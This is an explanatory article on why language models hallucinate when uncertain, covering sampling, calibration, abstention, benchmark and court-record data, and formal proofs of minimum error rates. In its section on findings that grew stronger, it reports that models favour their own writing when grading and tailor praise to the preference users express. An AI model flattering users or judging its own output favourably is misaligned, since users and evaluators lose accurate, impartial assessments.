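# Why language models hallucinate when they are uncertain, and which prompts reduce it

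## What hallucination and uncertainty mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. A leading explanation is that when a model is uncertain, because it lacks a fact or the question is faulty or incomplete, it produces a plausible answer when it should say that it cannot answer.

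*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature article by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, opens with an example. In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and one real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

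### How a model writes an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" is .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. It repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the text.

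A setting called temperature changes the odds of the draw. The program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it rises to .95. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable but adds no information about which continuation is true.

The program answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer comes next, "Charles" should get a high probability, and after "Charles", so should "Darwin". After "PGGB stands for", the probabilities also add up to one, so the program always draws some continuation, even if no training text spelled out the abbreviation. No step checks whether the sentence is true. "I don't know" is a possible continuation, but the program will write it only if the model gives it enough probability.

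The model learns these probabilities in training. In pretraining, it predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If "all" comes next, the penalty is about 0.82 if the model gave it a probability of .44, and about 2.53 if it gave it .08. Training therefore favours whatever people wrote, and as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the text has no labels that mark statements as true or false.

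Pretraining "builds a document completer", as Anthropic's *How AI gets its character* puts it, and post-training turns that completer into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people usually pick the better of two responses and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they picked. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) observes that models fresh from pretraining rarely express doubt, because they learned from text that mostly sounds authoritative. Much of a chatbot's willingness to admit ignorance therefore has to come from post-training.

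### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. The three PGGB answers fit this definition. Researchers disagree, however, about what a statement should be checked against, and about whether an error still counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. The term later came to cover any false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues use an example about Sherlock Holmes to show how these definitions conflict. A passage in the prompt places him at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the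 model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

Errors that contradict a supplied document need separate treatment, because the right information is in the prompt. In another invented example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that TechCorp missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says TechCorp exceeded them. By contrast, when a model relying only on its training names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, a gap in what it learned could explain the error.

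*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly distinguishes input-contradicting ("intrinsic") from knowledge-gap ("extrinsic") hallucinations, but links the first kind to uncertainty as well, arguing that the input is often ambiguous or insufficient. That may be true of many such errors, but not of the TechCorp summary, whose source was clear and complete. Researchers still define hallucination in different ways. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows earlier work in treating it as a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and factuality as a separate property. A claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

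Yona and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors. They consider a wrong answer with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Liu and colleagues argue that graders should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. They add that a vague "likely" is hard to mark wrong, whereas evidence can count against "70% likely".

ChatGPT's answer began with the remark that PGGB can stand for different things depending on context, then presented an invented meaning as one of the most common. The remark sounds cautious, but it concerned only which meaning the user had in mind. The answer contained no doubt about whether the invented meaning existed.

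### Two places where uncertainty enters

A language model is uncertain to the degree that its probabilities, repeated answers or internal state leave the right answer open. Uncertainty can arise while the model generates an answer, because it never learned the fact or cannot retrieve it when the prompt is worded a particular way. It can also arise earlier, when the model has to judge whether the prompt is true, complete and clear enough to answer.

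Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models should decline to answer. For a query *x* and a response *y*, *a(x)* is the degree to which the query can be answered, and *c(x, y)* is the model's confidence in that response, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The system should decline if either is zero. (A third function covers human values, such as refusing dangerous requests, which is a separate subject.) The value of *a(x)* does not depend on the response, because the query itself may be ambiguous, leave out something essential, rest on a false premise, or ask for something that nobody could know.

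The two kinds of uncertainty also have different remedies. Yona and colleagues contrast "I do not recall X" with "It depends on what you meant by X". A model that never learned a fact needs more knowledge, but more knowledge will not reveal which of two meanings a user intended, so the model needs to ask a clarifying question.

PGGB raises both problems. The four letters alone are an incomplete question, and a model may be unable to expand them correctly even after the user adds context. The problems can also compound, because gaps in what the model learned can keep it from detecting a mistake in a question.

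### Reading uncertainty from the outside

Someone who wants to know how uncertain a model is, without opening up the network, can look at three things.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's uncertainty. If the words of an answer had low probability, the model could plausibly have continued differently. But the other continuations may be different wordings of the same fact, so low probability does not always mean the model is uncertain about the fact itself.

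Comparing the meanings of repeated answers avoids this, and a measure called semantic entropy quantifies how much those meanings differ. In the 2025 preprint of the Nature article, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues report asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the real date is in autumn.

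Verbal confidence is the level of certainty that a model states in words or numbers, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates this statement token by token, like any other text. Wen and colleagues cite several studies that found verbal confidence too high.

### Calibration

A model's confidence figures are useful only if they match how often its answers are right. The usual standard is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues explain with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same match holds for every other probability they use. Likewise, when a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

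A well-calibrated model can still lack discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. If it rains on 60% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 60% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Yona and colleagues give the equivalent example of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

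Kalai and colleagues consider two models that attach 0% confidence to every answer. The one that is always wrong has no calibration error, while the one that is always right has the worst calibration error possible. They describe the first model as hallucinating all the time. But if a hallucination requires the absence of doubt, whether this model hallucinates depends on whether the user sees the 0%.

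### Abstention and coverage

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. The error rate among answers is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and would get 60 right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. It could instead skip half of them, either at random or by picking out the ones where it is least certain. Illustrative figures might look like this:

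| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Skip 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Skip the 50 least certain | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 10% |

Skipping questions at random halves the number of wrong answers, but the answers the user does receive are as likely to be wrong as before. The last policy does better because the model's uncertainty partly predicts which answers are wrong. However, this policy also withholds 15 answers that would have been right.

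Real comparisons mix the two effects. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8%, and gave no answer on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer on 63.2%. Wrong answers fell by almost three quarters, but the error rate among answered questions fell only from about 79% to about 57%. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered as few as GPT-5-mini, its wrong answers would have dropped to about 29% of all questions, which is most of the way to GPT-5-mini's 20.8%.

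### Three claims about uncertainty

"Models hallucinate when they are uncertain" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The claim that language models hallucinate when they are uncertain can mean that a missing fact or a defective prompt causes the false answer. Kalai and colleagues hold a version of this view, and add that training and grading push models to guess when they are uncertain. If they are right, supplying the fact or repairing the prompt should often remove the error. An experimenter can test this by changing only the information or prompt the model receives.

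A more modest claim is that false answers tend to come with more uncertainty, meaning lower probabilities or more disagreement between attempts. If so, uncertainty could help catch errors even if it doesn't cause them. The claim fails when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

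Yona and colleagues place the fault in the model's failure to express uncertainty. They want "I am uncertain" to mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They consider this more attainable than eliminating errors, since the words need to match only the model's own state and not the world. But if a hallucination is defined as an error without a sign of doubt, a prompt that makes the model hedge every sentence would eliminate hallucinations without correcting any errors. Yona and colleagues rule this out because the user couldn't tell which answers the model is less certain about. A fair test therefore has to check whether the hedged answers are the ones the model would change on a second attempt.

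The claims have different implications for the PGGB question. If uncertainty causes the false expansions, then telling the chatbot where the abbreviation appeared, or giving it a page that spells it out, should eliminate them. If uncertainty is a sign of false expansions, one chatbot asked ten times should give a variety of them. The disagreement among three different chatbots does not show this, because each might repeat its own invention every time. If the fault is in how the chatbot expresses uncertainty, "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would have been acceptable if the chatbot had plainly said it was a guess.

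## How often current models hallucinate: benchmarks, usage data and court records

Estimates of how often chatbots invent answers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and from records of mistakes that people found after someone had used a chatbot. The two seem to disagree. The best models of late 2026 do much better on benchmarks than those of a year earlier, but courts and researchers keep finding more invented citations.

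### Accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose none for abstaining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

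On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. But two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

The company's own definition of that rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, has a net score 12 points below its accuracy, so it got about 12% of all the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its rate is about 57% (12 divided by 21). The published scores are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

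Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the figure to one more decimal place but describes it as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If Gemini 4 Carbon met that threshold, it failed on at most 55% of questions, so it hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions.

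The table below converts these rates into counts per 100 questions. The counts for Gemini 4 Carbon are based on an assumed score of exactly 45 correct answers. The table also includes a hypothetical small model that knows very little and usually declines to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Error rate among answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% | 57% |
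| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% accurate | 45 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 5% | 4.2% |
| Imaginary small model | 5 | 7.6 | 87.4 | 60% | 8% |

Fable 5.2 has by far the highest hallucination rate of the three, yet about 87% of its answers are right. Most of the small model's answers are wrong, but its rate is only 8% because it rarely answers. Very small models do rank well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current list with 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B came first on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis with 1%. On SimpleQA, the same formula would give o4-mini a rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini 25%, a much wider gap than the one between the percentages of their answers that are wrong.

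Under the table's assumption, Fable 5.2 gives 34 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 10 more wrong ones. That makes Fable the better choice for someone who checks the answers anyway, but Gemini is better if one unnoticed error would do more harm than three or four right answers do good.

The rate is only indirect evidence that models hallucinate when they are uncertain. Artificial Analysis describes it as counting wrong answers where the model "should have refused or admitted to not knowing". But it also counts confident errors that a model would repeat every time, and a grader can't tell from a single wrong answer whether the model was guessing.

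Models have improved a lot on this test. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero, so their right answers barely outnumbered their wrong ones. On a later Artificial Analysis list for the same version, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate among all models was 17%. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.2 still reached 79%. There is little sign that models improved by memorizing questions that leaked into their training data. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and memorization should have made them higher.

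Hallucination rates from other benchmarks may not be comparable to these numbers. Voss cites a July 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models hallucinate when summarizing a supplied text, not when recalling facts. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 7% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3.3%.

### Weaknesses that have faded and grown

Many published error rates describe models that newer ones have since replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old the models were in 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old (almost 16 months) when the study appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated models that were at least a year old.

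In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked how much this matters by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

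The finding that language models often invent references is out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the best current models as zero or close to it. Models have also largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenge them.

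Other kinds of hallucination, including false statements about niche subjects and invented names of software packages, have become less common but haven't disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect if missing knowledge causes many of the errors, since a model is least likely to have learned niche facts. But the trend alone doesn't establish that cause. A model may invent fewer references because it knows more real ones, or because it has become more likely to respond that it can't supply any.

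The three findings that grew stronger concern judgment more than factual recall. Models favour their own writing when they grade texts, adjust their praise to match the preference the user has expressed, and pick some numbers far more often than others when asked for random ones.

An expired finding can still hold for some models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20 models. Queen and Zou note that some current models still invent citations, so the good results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 may not apply to smaller or older models.

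### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Missing knowledge can't explain an error on a question that the same model usually gets right. Google DeepMind tests for such errors with Humanity's First Exam, which it released on 24 November 2026. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the questions as grade-school arithmetic, basic reading comprehension and simple logic. Each model gets every question several times, and earns credit for a question only if it is right every time.

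OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 92.4% of the questions correctly on every attempt, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. When a single correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The best models can therefore answer nearly all of these questions, but even GPT-6.2 Astra gets about one in thirteen wrong at least once.

The share of its answers that are wrong can be much lower than one in thirteen, because a score on this exam depends heavily on how many times each question is repeated. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten attempts without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

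These mistakes fit a broad version of the claim that models hallucinate when they are uncertain, because the model's repeated answers disagree even though it has everything it needs to solve the problem. Asking the same question again would often expose such an error. The exam covers a narrow range of tasks, though, and Rojas points out that scores change with how much computing a model uses for each answer.

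### Chatbots in use

People don't usually ask chatbots exam questions, so the most useful figure would be the share of false statements in ordinary conversations. Developers can best measure this because they run the services. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI, but they come from internal benchmarks. On these, GPT-6.1 Terra reduced the rate of factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7%, or about one response in six at a low reasoning-effort setting. If OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its benchmarks, the rate in everyday conversations could be far lower.

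Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* comes somewhat closer to everyday use. It tested six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 questions about the day's news, covering six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% right, but accuracy was lower for Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. Accuracy is probably lower in everyday use, because the test was multiple choice and people asking about the news don't supply a list of answers that includes the right one.

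### Invented citations in papers and court filings

Fabricated citations are one of the few kinds of hallucination that outsiders can count in real documents, because they can check whether a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers from four large repositories. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

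This estimate is consistent with the finding that the best models now rarely invent references. It is for 2025, before the release of the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, and researchers also use weaker ones. Whether the chatbot searches for references also matters. Tay, head of data services at the library of Singapore Management University, attributes almost all invented references to general-purpose chatbots that piece together plausible ones from patterns in their training data.

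Users who don't check references add to the total. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. An invented citation in a published paper therefore means that a model produced it and the authors, reviewers and editors all missed it. If authors checked more carefully, the count would fall even if models invented as many references as before.

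Courts have a stronger reason to check, because opposing lawyers look up the cases. Voss reports that a public database listed 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports over 2,000 cases in October but does not limit the count to the United States, so the difference may not reflect growth.

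Lawyers who are caught citing fake cases don't always check their next draft. Masnick, of the website Techdirt, wrote in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

Better models should produce fewer fake citations, so an eightfold increase in a year suggests that something else changed as well. More lawyers may be using chatbots, and judges and opponents may have learned to look for invented cases. The database can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't count the error-free filings that lawyers prepared with AI. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. So 1,598 is a minimum for the number of US cases affected, and it can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

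These counts also reveal little about how prompts affect hallucination. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for five cases supporting an argument may get invented cases that a colleague would have avoided by pasting in real judgments or by allowing the chatbot to say it knows of none. The database would include the first lawyer's filing but not the second's, and it wouldn't show what either of them typed. AA-Omniscience has the opposite limitation because it asks every model the same questions. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the rankings can't show whether a model would have abstained more often if asked differently.

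## Mathematical proofs: why learning from text leads to wrong guesses

A record of wrong answers can't show why a model gave them. Theorists have therefore asked whether a model that imitates its training text well would still produce falsehoods if every sentence in that text were true. For some kinds of facts it would, at a rate that depends on how often those facts appear in the text.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. When someone types that sentence on a phone, it helps if the keyboard suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the same program made up whole sentences about who ate what, where and when, most of them would be false. Pretraining optimizes a model to predict the next word, as the keyboard does, but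 users want it to make true statements.

Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum hallucination rate in a simplified setting without prompts. In their Nature article, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know".

### Turning a generator into a classifier

The argument in Nature connects writing text to a simpler task, sorting texts into valid ones and errors. Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers, programs that sort things into two classes, make mistakes. If every language model also works as a classifier, the same causes should lead it to produce false statements.

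A finite set of plausible texts consists of a set of valid texts, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model has a distribution *q* and generates the text *x* with probability *q(x)*. Its error rate, *err*, is the total probability that *q* gives to errors.

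Suppose a test consists of texts to be classified as valid or invalid. Half come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. The model is not asked in words whether a text is valid. Instead, a rule classifies each text *x* using the model's probabilities: accept *x* if *q(x)* is greater than 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. The misclassification rate, *mis*, is the share of texts that this rule classifies wrongly.

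Theorem 1 of the article relates the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible errors than valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. If *T* is the set of texts that the rule accepts, δ is the absolute difference between *q(T)*, how often the model generates these texts, and *p(T)*, how often they occur in the training distribution.

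The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistakes separately. Each error the rule accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to *err* as to *mis*.

The other mistakes are valid texts that the rule rejects. Suppose rejected texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They are half as common on the exam, so the rule gets 15% of the exam wrong by rejecting them. If δ is zero, the model also generates rejected texts 30% of the time. Only a small part of that 30% can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the share of the exam that the rule gets wrong.

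The bound can be tight. Suppose a model knows nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the exam wrong. The model's probabilities are all below the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

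The theorem holds for every model, including one that always writes "I don't know" and never makes an error. If 80% of the training text states a date and 20% says "I don't know", that model gets 40% of the exam wrong, but its δ is 0.8 because it imitates the text poorly. The bound is then twice 40% minus 80%, which is zero, so the theorem allows the model to make no errors.

### Why training keeps the miscalibration term small

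Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, but the model generates them only 60% of the time. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to keep the total at one, would reduce pretraining's average logarithmic penalty. Training should therefore move the model in that direction until the two percentages match.

Kalai and colleagues make this exact. If *s* is the factor, the average penalty changes by

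−p(T) × ln(s) + ln(s × q(T) + 1 − q(T))

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), and its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small rescaling would improve the model, so training has not reached a minimum.

This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training has run long enough to find it. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the article offers some evidence that real models behave this way, because the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But Kalai and Vempala, who cite the same result, point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

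The theorem also doesn't use "calibration" in the usual sense of confidence matching accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "probabilistic" miscalibration, where generated samples don't match a given distribution, from "semantic" miscalibration, where confidence doesn't reflect correctness. The δ in Theorem 1 is closer to the probabilistic kind. A chatbot that declined every question it would get wrong could have excellent confidence estimates and a large δ. So the theorem doesn't imply that teaching a model to judge its own confidence makes it hallucinate.

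### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

Theorem 1 matters only where the model is bound to fail the exam. That happens with arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the example of *The Shining* coming out in 1977. No rule determines the year, so a model has to learn it from its training text. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind inequalities such as 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

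A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often arbitrary facts missing from a training set will come up. If we remove one example from the training set at random, the remaining examples will lack its fact if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

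Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

Suppose a training set has 100 million examples that each state someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. The share of such examples, here 20%, is the singleton rate. If users' questions follow the same distribution as the examples, about 20% of the questions will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model will still answer with a date, because every training example states one, and it will be right about once in 365 attempts. So it will get about 20% of all birthday questions wrong.

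A model could memorize all 20 million singletons without contradicting this result. Their number matters because it indicates how many other birthdays never appeared in the data. The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples covered one million celebrities, about 95% of the people in the data would be singletons, but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

Theorem 3 states the result in full. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

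err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *sr* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. The formula uses the question with the fewest wrong answers, but every birthday question has 364. The theorem assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the right answers to the other questions.

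The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues relies on training being unable to depend on an answer that isn't in the training data. For a person whose birthday isn't in the data, one can therefore treat the true date as if it were picked at random after training. No algorithm can guess such a date better than chance.

The same theorem includes a limit in the other direction. Kalai and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and picks at random when it answers an unseen question. With the same 99% probability, its error rate is at most

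sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

The minimum rate therefore can't be much higher than the singleton rate. The table applies both formulas to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration.

| Birthday examples in training | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum error rate for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
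| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The 20% figure is an approximation that needs a lot of data. With 1,000 examples, the formula for the minimum gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. The formula is still much better than Kalai and Vempala's original bound, which subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which is more than the entire singleton rate of 20%.

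Country capitals are also arbitrary facts, but they appear repeatedly in the training text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem puts the minimum error rate at about zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

Adding more "I don't know" responses to the training text isn't enough to solve the birthday problem, as the memorizing model shows. Suppose the writers of the text answer 90% of questions about a certain person's birthday with the date and the rest with "I don't know." If the model happened to see none of those dates, it will copy the ratio and state a random date 90% of the time. The writers gave the date because they knew it, but the model learns how often people answer such questions, which is a poor guide to whether it has the answer itself.

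More training data would help more slowly than one might expect, because language has a long tail of rare items. For any fixed distribution of questions, the share missing from the training data shrinks toward zero as the data grows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that even as models and their training data grow, the data will always include new items that appear only once. Its estimates suggest that the share of these singletons falls more slowly for Wikipedia articles and stories than for programming problems.

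The theory also suggests why false answers might come with uncertainty. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so it should give different dates when asked repeatedly. The three different birthdays a chatbot gave for Kalai fit this prediction. But the prediction depends on the fact being arbitrary and the model being calibrated, and neither is certain for a chatbot in everyday use.

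### When the model is the problem

A model can also fail the exam on facts that do follow a pattern, if it can't represent the pattern or did not learn it in training. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his", but a trigram model makes the same prediction for both because it sees only "out of".

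The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must give each ending the same probability both times. If the two beginnings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it will be wrong half the time. More training text wouldn't help, because the word that determines the right ending is not one of the two the model uses.

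Theorem 4 generalizes the example to questions with exactly one right answer among at least *C* choices:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here *opt* is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve on the exam, with any weights and any threshold for the rule. For the trigram example, *C* is 2 and *opt* is one half, so the minimum error rate is also one half. This theorem has no miscalibration term, so a trigram model can't get below that minimum by becoming less calibrated, and this setting doesn't allow abstention.

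Letter counting is a more recent case. In OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, missing information can't explain the difference.

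Invented references may belong here too. Authors publicize their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on personal web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few titles to appear only once in the training text, and see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because the model's weights also have to store many other kinds of information. If so, a database built from the same training text could answer correctly where the model fails.

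Queen and Zou's finding that the best current models rarely invent references fits this explanation. Better models can overcome a lack of capacity, but even they can't learn a birthday that their training text never mentioned. However, the newer models may also abstain more readily, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of greater capacity.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that no architecture, training method or prompt can eliminate hallucination. The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, in a formal world where each question has exactly one correct output.

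The proof uses diagonalization, a technique from the mathematician Georg Cantor. It starts with a numbered list of all the models of some broad type, such as those that run in polynomial time, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then constructs a set of correct answers in which the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

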